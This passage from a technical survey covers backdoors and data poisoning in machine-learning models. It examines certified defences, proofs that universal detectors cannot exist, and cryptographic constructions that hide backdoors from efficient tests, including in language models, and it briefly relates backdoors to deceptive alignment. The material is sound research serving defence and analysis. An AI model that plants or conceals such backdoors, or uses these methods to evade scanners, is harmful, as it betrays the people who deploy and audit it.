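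| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |

For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in Xian and colleagues' experiments had clean accuracy above 93%, though they used a different network. The method works well for digits because a model can learn to recognise them from very few examples.

*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) replaces the fixed groups with random samples. If 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures are poisoned and each model trains on 100 random draws, about 85% of the models never see a poisoned picture. With 1,000 models, 91.1% of test pictures had a correct answer that no choice of 100 poisoned examples could change. An altered example counts only once here. The certificate is probabilistic because the defender must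 estimate from a limited number of models how often each answer would win. Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger number of poisoned examples without assuming something about how the individual models learn.

In both methods, the picture being classified may contain a trigger. The certificate then means that the vote is the same as if the models had been trained on clean data and given the same triggered picture. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that these methods therefore stop a backdoor only if its trigger would fail on models trained without any poison. They offer no protection against the natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models.

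### Drowning the trigger in noise

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes limits on both the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. The defence makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to each, trains a model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. This is a form of randomised smoothing, which researchers first used against adversarial examples. If the noise is large compared with the trigger, the models learn almost the same thing whether or not the trigger is there. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) had already found the idea feasible in theory but of limited effectiveness.

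Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the attacker put the same trigger on at most r training pictures, the trigger cannot have changed the result as long as

trigger size < σ/(2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where size and σ mean the same as for CBD. With σ = 1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the limit is 1.28 for one poisoned picture, 0.13 for 100 and 0.08 for 250. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, already gives a size of 0.22. So for 250 poisoned pictures, the certificate doesn't cover even a uniform change too faint to see.

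RAB also does not correct wrong labels. Its guarantee is relative to models trained on the same labels but without the trigger patterns, and Weber and colleagues state that it does not cover an attacker who only changes labels.

### Newer certificates, and the buyer of a finished model

Two papers from 2026 relax some of these conditions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies a prediction against limited changes to the training data and the test input together, so it also covers a trigger that has some effect on a clean model, if the trigger is small enough. Both training and classification must be randomised, for example by adding noise.

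The proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how much a change in the data can affect the outcome of a random procedure. If X is the original data and input and X′ is any version the attacker is allowed to produce, then for every outcome

P(outcome given X) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome given X′) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that describe the procedure. Suppose ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, and the classifier answers "stop sign" with probability 0.9. After the attack, the probability is still at least e^(−0.3) × (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.66, so "stop sign" remains the most likely answer. With ε = 0.7, this lower bound would be 0.44, and this pair of values would no longer give a certificate. The paper gets stronger results by using the whole range of valid pairs of ε and δ, and demonstrates the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

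*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) certifies standard training procedures without requiring any changes to them. Its method is sound, meaning it never certifies a result that an allowed attack could change, and complete, meaning it certifies every result that no allowed attack could change.

All these certificates for limited poisoning apply to a training process, so a buyer who receives only the finished model cannot use them. The buyer doesn't know which examples went into the model or whether the supplier followed the procedure. A dishonest supplier could plant the same backdoor in 26 of 50 models and describe all 50 as the product of partition and voting. The votes on clean pictures would look normal, but any certificate calculated from them would be meaningless. To rule this out, the buyer would have to obtain the data and repeat the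 training.

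## Can one detector catch every backdoor?

CBD's certificate covers only triggers that are small and survive noise, and every other guarantee for a detector has similar limits. A buyer who knows nothing about the attacker would prefer a detector that works against any backdoor. Three theoretical papers examine whether such a detector can exist, and their answers differ mainly because their assumptions about what the attacker can choose differ.

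### Clean data or poisoned data?

Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test. Clean examples come from a distribution P₀. To poison the training set, an attacker replaces each of its N examples with probability γ, drawing the replacements from another distribution, Pb. The detector must decide whether this happened, and its risk (the average of its two error rates) must be at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and Pb.

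They compare four types of detector, each with more information than the one before:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The finished model and some clean examples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean examples |
| 2 | The training data and an exact description of P₀ |
| 3 | The training data and exact descriptions of P₀ and Pb |

The buyer of a finished model needs a Type 0 detector. A defender with more information can do anything that a defender with less can do. One with the training data can train the model and pass it to a Type 0 detector, one who knows P₀ can generate clean examples, and one who knows Pb can ignore it. So if a Type 0 detector with a risk of 5% existed, detectors of every other type could match it. A proof that no Type 2 detector can reach 5% therefore also rules out Type 0 and Type 1 detectors that do, since their task is harder.

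Even a Type 3 detector can fail. Its risk is at least

½ − (γN/2) · TV(P₀, Pb)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. With 100 training examples and one in 1,000 poisoned on average, the risk is at least 0.45, because most such training sets contain no poison. To exclude hopeless cases in which the distributions are nearly identical, Pichler and colleagues require success only when TV is at least 1 − β. The parameter β therefore limits the overlap.

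Their Theorem 1 applies to Type 2 detectors. Let K be the number of different examples that could exist. If K is infinite and some overlap is allowed, no detector can guarantee a lower risk than a coin flip. If K is finite, a risk of α requires a training set of at least

N ≥ ½ ln(2α) + √(¼ (ln 2α)² + (βK − 1) · ln(1/(2α)))

Take α = 0.05 and β = 0.5. If ten yes-or-no features describe each example, K is 1,024. The square root is then 34.3. Adding ½ ln(0.1), or −1.15, gives 33.2, so the training set needs at least 34 examples. For a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels, K is 2⁷⁸⁴ and the minimum is about 10¹¹⁸ examples. More clean examples would not help the defender, because the bound does not depend on their number.

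The bound gives a necessary size, which may not be sufficient. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible if

α > 2K · exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/K²)

The detector in this proof counts how often each possible example occurs and compares the counts with P₀. For the ten features, with 10% of the data poisoned, the formula gives a sample size of about 2.2 billion. The gap between the two results is wide, even for very simple data.

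The proof of Theorem 1 resembles the birthday problem. Suppose all K examples are equally likely in clean data. The attacker picks a random list of βK of them and draws all the poison from it. Without access to the list, the detector can distinguish poison from clean data only because items from a shorter list repeat sooner. Repeats become likely only when N approaches the square root of the list's length, so the bound grows with √(βK).

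This construction also limits what the theorem implies about dangerous backdoors. As long as no item from the list repeats, the poisoned training set, averaged over all possible lists, has the same distribution as a clean one. The same is true of the model trained on it, so the proof gives no reason to think that the attacker has gained a working trigger. The definition still counts this as a backdoor because it requires only that some data came from a different distribution.

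A small example in the same paper does have a working attack. The data are points in a plane, in two groups with different labels, and the detector checks whether the points have the expected distribution along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction flips labels and moves the points so that the distribution along it stays the same. With half of 150 points poisoned, the classifier's decision boundary moved but the detector found nothing unusual (p = 0.24). A detector that checked another direction might have caught the attack, but the attacker could have adapted to that one too.

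### What "universal" means

Pichler and colleagues call a detector universal, or adversary-unaware, if it must work while assuming nothing about the attacker's strategy except the minimum distance between the distributions. They prove that for every such detector there is an attack that defeats it, though not necessarily the same one for each detector. They call the search for universal methods "an exercise in futility", but add that detection can work in specific scenarios.

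The proof requires a large set of allowed attacks, so it does not apply if a defender can justify a smaller set. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes a small patch that works on every input, and Khilar's method assumes fine-tuning from a trusted model. Pichler and colleagues show that a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples does almost as well as a Type 3 detector if the set is narrow enough that a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise data from a different distribution.

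*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that a learner can defend against a backdoor without knowing which trigger the attacker used, only the range of candidates. The learner must know enough about those candidates to search for a classifier that resists all of them on the training set. If the resulting learning problem is simple enough and there is enough data, the learner will, with high probability, either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or correctly reject the training set as corrupted.

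### Why a trigger looks like a feature

Nobody can write down P₀, the distribution of clean data, for photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this undermines the usual view of poisoned examples as outliers. Statisticians can find outliers with guarantees when they know something about the clean data, for example that it follows a normal distribution. No comparable description exists for pictures of cats, so there is no standard for how often a feature such as a hat should appear in them.

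Suppose 1% of the cats in a training set wear hats. An attacker may have pasted the hats on, or the photographers may have liked cats in hats. If the files are the same in both cases, any method that examines only the files must give the same answer.

Khaddaj and colleagues also show how attackers can violate common assumptions behind defences. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the network's internal activity, but an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others rely on the assumption that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean examples, which clean-label poisoning can violate. Levine and Feizi's partition method relies on features common enough for a model to learn from a small part of the data, but many useful features are too rare for that.

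Their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature, has an exact form. If p examples contain the trigger and each training run uses a share a of the data, they require

s(trigger, a·p) ≥ margin + s(other feature, a·p)

for every other feature that also occurs in p examples. Here s(feature, k) is the feature's strength, g(k + 1) − g(k), as defined earlier. The assumption has some justification, because a successful backdoor must take g from a low value without poison to a high value with all p examples. If g rises by 10 over 500 examples, it must rise by at least 0.02 per example somewhere along the way. But this doesn't guarantee a steep rise at the particular point a·p, or that no natural feature is steeper there.

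To estimate feature strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's output from the examples it was trained on. They prove that if the formula is accurate enough relative to the margin, the poisoned examples are the unique solution to an optimisation problem. Solving this problem exactly is too slow, so they search for good approximate solutions and remove the examples that appear in them most often, a shortcut the proof does not cover.

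The researchers tested eight poisoning set-ups. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered pictures ranged from 11% to 76%. After they removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, it ranged from 83% to 85%, while clean accuracy fell by roughly one to three percentage points. The assumption failed at first in one set-up with 5% of the data poisoned. Models trained on half the data had already seen so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the area under the ROC curve for feature strength from 0.61 to 0.99. The researchers could detect the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a defender would not know.

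### Judging one input at a time

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that cryptography can hide a backdoor from any efficient test of the model alone. Partly for this reason, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input-level detection. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all networks with a given architecture.
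2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender sees the complete function and can draw more inputs from D. The attacker knows the defender's method. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with at least that probability against every attacker.

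Without the random draw in step 2, the defender can lose even for very simple functions. Suppose the inputs are six-digit numbers, and each function in the class returns 1 for a single number and 0 for all others. An attacker who knows that the trigger is 482913 before choosing f can make f return 1 only for 482913 and f* return 1 only for some other random number. The functions differ on two of a million inputs, including the trigger. Whether the defender is given f or f*, it sees a function with one special number and an input unrelated to that number, so it can do no better than guess. The attacker has in effect removed a backdoor that was already in f.

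Now suppose the attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly an input on which f outputs 0, so f* has to output 1 there, which makes the trigger f*'s special number. A defender who rejects any input on which the function outputs 1 will win nearly every time. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the game needs something to break the symmetry between the original and the backdoored function, and that the random trigger does this.

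### The vote among retrained models

How well the defender can do depends on d, the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane in two can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. Classes with a higher VC dimension generally need more examples to learn.

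With unlimited computing time, the highest confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − c · d · ε)

where the constant c is between roughly ½ and 15. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one input in a million, the defender can guarantee a confidence of at least 98.5%, and no method can guarantee more than 99.95%.

To work out what the original function would have output, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a new function from these examples and runs it on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function.

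Each new function must be learned from enough examples to predict well, but few enough that the sample probably contains no input the backdoor has changed. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, or 200,000 when ε is one in a million, so each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing a changed input. A classic learning algorithm mispredicts at most d/m of the time (0.5% in this example), where m is the sample size plus one. The proof bounds the chance of a wrong majority by 2d/m, or 1%, if the suspect is the original function. If the suspect is the backdoored function, the bound is 4d/m, or 2%, plus a term that shrinks with the number of votes. Ignoring that term, the two bounds average 1.5%, which gives the 98.5%.

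No method can do much better. If a class has VC dimension d, there are d inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. An attacker can therefore change the label on one of these inputs without changing the labels on the others. The original and altered functions both belong to the class, so the defender has no reason to prefer either.

Levine and Feizi's certificate also uses a vote, but their models learn from the original training data. Here the suspect model supplies the labels, so a buyer who has only the finished model and some typical inputs could try this method. But the guarantee is weak for large networks. According to ARC, a network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If that dimension is a billion, the proof gives 95% confidence only when the backdoor changes the model's output on fewer than about one input in 300 billion. Real networks often learn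 from far fewer examples than this theory suggests, so the method may work better than its guarantee.

### What a defender can compute

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can replace it with any efficient algorithm that learns the class reliably from random examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. At 99% confidence, their proof uses votes from 922 newly trained functions. That number is modest in complexity theory, but training 922 language models would take a great deal of compute.

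Efficient defence is impossible for general circuits, which are programs built from simple logical operations and are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that an efficient obfuscator exists. The obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if two have the same size and behaviour, nobody can feasibly tell which one a rewritten version came from. The original function's answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function contains a modified key that works everywhere except at the trigger, where the program stores the opposite answer. A defender who has the obfuscated program and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing which answer is the original one, although the task would be easy with the unmodified key.

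Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a related limit for attackers who can only poison labels. If training on labelled examples installs a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. In experiments on four language models, a backdoor with a simple secret key became easier to recover as it became more effective. When recovering the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, the attack didn't work. However, the defender needs correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a buyer who suspects a backdoor usually has none. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights or choose the training randomness.

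Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k tests deep receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them. If a backdoor changes the tree's output on very few inputs, the trigger must therefore reach a very deep leaf in either the original tree or the backdoored one. The original tree was fixed before the trigger was drawn at random, so the trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf there and probably reaches one in the backdoored tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a deep leaf.

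For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender rejects any input that lands in a leaf receiving no more than one in 100,000 of all inputs, which means a leaf at a depth of at least 17. At most 1% of ordinary inputs can land in such leaves. The guarantee holds if the backdoor changes the tree's output on fewer than one input in ten billion. The defender runs the tree once and needs no training examples, while learning a tree takes many. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. They have no comparable method for neural networks, and they give an example of a logical formula with a backdoor in which every step looks ordinary even when the trigger is present.

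Model-level detection can also be computationally hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies the problem of deciding exactly whether a network of a common type has a trigger patch whose values come from a fixed list. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this is harder in the worst case than certifying that a network resists small changes to a given input. A precise description of the trigger therefore does not guarantee an efficient exact scanner, although many individual networks may still be easy to check.

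### What each attacker may choose

| | Pichler and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses | Clean and poison distributions, knowing the detector | The trigger and which training examples to alter | Input distribution, original function and backdoored function |
| Limit on the attacker | The distributions must differ by at least 1 − β | The trigger must be the strongest feature | The trigger is random, and few answers may change |
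| Defender has | The finished model, or more in the easier versions | The training data | The model, one input and typical examples |
| Result | No universal detector, except for very simple data | Poisoned examples can be found if the assumptions hold | Detection is possible with unlimited computing time, but not always efficiently |

Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to input-level detection. This is compatible with Christiano and colleagues' result because Pichler and colleagues let the attacker choose the distribution of triggered inputs, while the trigger in Christiano and colleagues' game comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The attacker in the game is stronger in another respect, since they can choose any function in the class and don't have to produce it by poisoning data.

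Most of the attacks in earlier sections break the game's central rule because the attacker chose the trigger, such as the yellow square in *BadNets* or the phrase in Khilar's backdoors. Christiano and colleagues' confidence figures therefore don't apply to these attacks, though the voting method might still work. Networks retrained on the suspect network's outputs for ordinary traffic signs would probably still recognise a stop sign with a yellow square on it, and their disagreement with the suspect network would reveal the trigger. The method would miss ImageNet's tennis ball if the retrained networks also learned to rely on it.

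A practitioner can reject any claim that a scanner detects all backdoors without assumptions, but none of these results shows that a particular scanner fails against the attacks it was built for. The useful questions to ask a vendor are which attacks the scanner was designed to detect and whether the model's supplier was limited to those. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger can seldom answer the second.

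## Can a backdoor be hidden from every efficient test?

Pichler and colleagues proved that every universal detector can be defeated by some attack, possibly a different one for each detector. A single backdoor that no detector could find would be worse for a buyer. Researchers have proved that such backdoors exist for certain kinds of network, assuming that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and that the detector is limited to a realistic amount of computing time.

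### Undetectability as a game

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave the standard definition of an undetectable backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. It then tells applicants, for a fee, how to alter a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

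The definition compares the training procedure that the bank ordered with a dishonest one that returns a classifier and a key. Anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer by changing an input slightly. A coin toss decides which procedure produces a model, and a tester who receives the model has to say which one it was. The tester's advantage is

advantage = |2 · P(correct verdict) − 1|

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, and a tester who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.1. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, the size of the problem, which could be the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every c, as 2⁻ⁿ does.

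Undetectability can be black-box or white-box, depending on the tester's access to the model. In the white-box version, the tester has the weights, the architecture and the training data. The tester does not receive a triggered input in either version, unlike the defender in Christiano and colleagues' run-time game.

An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower clean accuracy, because a tester could measure the drop. Undetectability is always relative to a clean model, which here means whatever the bank's chosen procedure would have produced. Other researchers compare backdoored models with other kinds of clean model, and some of those choices are hard to justify.

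### A backdoor that queries cannot find

The black-box result uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The backdoored model contains the original classifier and a signature check. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's answer.

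The backdoored model and the original can differ only on inputs with a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which no efficient tester can do if the scheme is secure. The tester therefore sees only the answers the original classifier would give. This argument works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already depends on them.

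Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights, but reading them does not reveal a trigger. The model contains only the public key, so trigger inversion would again mean forging a signature. An owner with the weights could therefore know that the backdoor exists without being able to activate it. The owner could still use the public key to recognise triggered inputs when they arrive, since checking a signature requires only that key.

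Language models can have a similar backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions directly into transformer weights, so that no efficient search can elicit the hidden behaviour. That construction isn't fully white-box undetectable either.

### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of network, which uses random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

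Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The numbers in gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution.

The dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but has a hidden relation to a secret vector s, the key. For nearly every i, the product gᵢ · s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input therefore shifts each cosine by about half a turn, and

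cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

All the features change sign, so the sum changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer whatever weights the training chose.

A tester can see every gᵢ but doesn't know s. To find the backdoor, the tester has to notice that the vectors bunch into evenly spaced bands along one unknown direction among very many. Cryptographers call this problem continuous learning with errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these lattice problems being hard.

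The rest of the proof is a reduction. Suppose a tester could distinguish the finished models. Then someone with a set of vectors of unknown origin could use them as the gᵢ, complete the training honestly and give the model to the tester. The tester's verdict would show whether the vectors were normal or bunched, which is the problem assumed to be hard.

The attacker changed only the random numbers, so the model would contain the backdoor even if the company gave the bank a cryptographic proof that it had run the agreed program on the agreed data. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that this helps only a customer who is buying computing power, not one who relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the model.

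This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version does not. The difference between an input and its triggered version is the key itself, so anyone who sees one such pair can trigger the backdoor on other inputs. The proof also depends on a layer that stays random, while ordinary networks train all their layers. The key may also give its holder little advantage, because someone without it can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for these networks than the key provides (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*).

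In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with two standard numerical libraries, so an attacker would not need special software. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no evidence of a difference from clean models. This is consistent with the theorem but adds little support, because the theorem covers every efficient test and they tried only a few. They did not reproduce the reduction from lattice problems.

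### When unlimited computing does not help

Bogdanov and colleagues go further for a different kind of backdoor. Their networks begin with a fixed random layer that compresses n input values into m. The trainer knows a vector z that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Two quite different inputs can therefore produce nearly the same output, unlike in an ordinary adversarial example, where a slight change to the input changes the answer. An attacker might use this backdoor to prevent a sensitive system from detecting something.

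Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any tester's advantage is at most √(m/n), however much computing time it has. If the layer compresses 10,000 values into one, the bound is about 0.01.

A tester with unlimited time could find z, but this would not show that the model is backdoored, because honest random layers have vectors like z too. Finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The backdoored model differs only in that somebody already knows one of its vectors, and no inspection of the model can show what its trainer knows.

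The theorem applies to some deep networks, but not typical ones. The first layer must stay random, the inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences between their inputs by much.

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks, including language models. They turn a network into a circuit of logical operations, add a backdoor, obfuscate the circuit and turn the result back into a network. Christiano and colleagues also used obfuscation in their impossibility proof. Bogdanov and colleagues describe obfuscation as far from practical and note that even the honest models in the 2024 result must contain obfuscated circuits. Ordinary developers do not put such circuits in their models, so a buyer who found one would have good reason to reject the model even without proof of a backdoor.

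### What Sparse Backdoor proves

None of this covers the classifiers people download from public hubs. Goldwasser and colleagues could compare the attacker's random numbers with a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of weights produced by honestly training a deep network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by constructing the clean models themselves. They start with an honestly trained image classifier and add random noise to some of the weights in its fully connected layers, the final layers that turn a picture's features into class scores. Classifiers with their backdoor, called Sparse Backdoor, contain the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal, and the tester must distinguish them from the clean ones.

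They prove that this is at least as hard as a statistical problem called Sparse PCA detection. The problem gives an algorithm t random vectors with d entries each and asks which of two distributions they came from:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θ · vvᵀ)

In the first, the vectors vary equally in all directions. In the second, the variance is 1 + θ times as large along an unknown direction v with only k non-zero entries. Statisticians conjecture that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the two much better than by guessing if k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than k · √(log d / t).

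The reduction resembles the one for random features. Someone with t vectors of unknown origin scales them, adds them to t columns of the classifier's weights and passes the model to the tester. The model is distributed exactly like a noisy clean one if the vectors came from the first distribution, and exactly like a backdoored one if they came from the second. A tester that can tell the two kinds of model apart would therefore solve Sparse PCA detection with the same advantage. For a classifier with several fully connected layers, Choudhary and colleagues change one layer at a time and add up the tester's advantages at each step.

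### How well the attack did in tests

Choudhary and colleagues tried three networks on three sets of pictures, with ten runs for each combination. The averages, in per cent, were:

| Pictures | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
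| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The paper's summary reports an attack success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10 and a loss of 1.5 to 8.5 points of clean accuracy. But in the full results, the loss ranges from 0.2 to 9.1 points, and the attack works much less reliably on the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset.

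They then ran three scanners that search for a trigger, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, on ten backdoored and ten noisy clean models for each combination. They measured each scanner's advantage as the absolute difference between its detection rate and false positive rate. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 across all three.

An average of 0.12 is no better than chance. The score ignores the sign and is based on few models, so a scanner that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16. Over all nine combinations, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean ones. UNICORN did a little better, flagging 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones. The tests did not include a scanner like DFBScanner, which measures the final layer's weights, although the attack changes that layer among others.

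### How far the theorem reaches

Eggen and colleagues object that the theorem uses a noisy version of the original classifier as the clean model, rather than the original itself or anything that ordinary training produces. Choudhary and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that the noise hardly affects what the classifier does. The noisy version agreed with the original on 97.2% to nearly 100% of test images, so any sound detector should label it clean.

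That reply is convincing if a detector must accept every model that behaves well, but a public hub can be stricter. If honest suppliers don't add unexplained noise to their final layers, the hub could reject every model that has it and turn away very few honest suppliers. The theorem does not rule out this policy, though the hub would need a way to recognise the noise.

The theorem also gives no rate at which the tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, so it provides no figure for a layer with 512 inputs like the one in ResNet-18. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The hardness of Sparse PCA detection is itself a conjecture, supported mainly by another conjecture that no efficient algorithm can spot a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

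A more serious problem is that the tested backdoors seem far too strong for the theorem to cover. For the theorem to apply, θ should be much smaller than k · √(log d / t), which is roughly 0.5k to 0.8k for the layers in the experiments. The reported values of θ run from 128k to 1,164k. Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ does not grow faster than k, which is compatible with the condition in the limit. But with ten altered columns and θ = 419k, the lowest value for ResNet-18, the bound would exceed θ only in a layer with more than 10⁷⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ inputs.

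Simple tests should therefore work on these models, and the paper's figures suggest they would. On CIFAR-10, the noisy clean ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both sets of accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a tester who flagged every model below 85% would have an advantage of more than 0.9. This test requires knowing what accuracy to expect, which the tester in the game does but a buyer usually doesn't.

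Under the theorem's conditions, even a defender with the original classifier should be unable to tell a backdoored model from one with only noise added. But such a defender could measure how far the weights had moved. Based on the reported θ, the squared size of that change in ResNet-18 should be at least 19 times as large on average with the backdoor as with noise alone.

Choudhary and colleagues' proof therefore covers only faint signals in very wide layers. They showed separately that three scanners miss much stronger signals in layers of ordinary width. They have not demonstrated a backdoor that works well in a network of practical size and also meets the proof's condition for being hard to detect. The attack needs fully connected layers at the end of the network, and they leave open whether it would work on language or speech.

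Eggen and colleagues present an alternative attack on ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. It strengthens a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the attack is undetectable. Their reasoning is that a tester would have to distinguish between two distributions of weights that nobody knows.

### Why poisoned labels cannot hide a secret rule

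Attackers who can only poison data have much less freedom, and the proof of Kaneko's result on poisoned labels shows why. The backdoor has a rule V that outputs 1 if the input x contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. A rule can cover unlimited triggers, such as every sentence in a certain style, so blocking known triggers isn't enough. The attacker labels m examples with V and trains a model to misbehave on those with V(x) = 1. The rule may influence training only through these labels, and the examples must come from the same distribution as the inputs the backdoor will operate on.

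Suppose the attack succeeds, so the model misbehaves on nearly all triggered inputs and few others. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the attacker's training procedure on them to get a model with the same kind of backdoor. The defender can then test whether a new input is a trigger by checking whether this model misbehaves on it. If the training typically produces a backdoor that misses 5% of triggers and fires on 3% of other inputs, this reconstruction of V will typically have the same error rates.

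No efficient training procedure can install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, because the procedure would then be an efficient way to learn the rule. A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the weights, training learned it from the labels.

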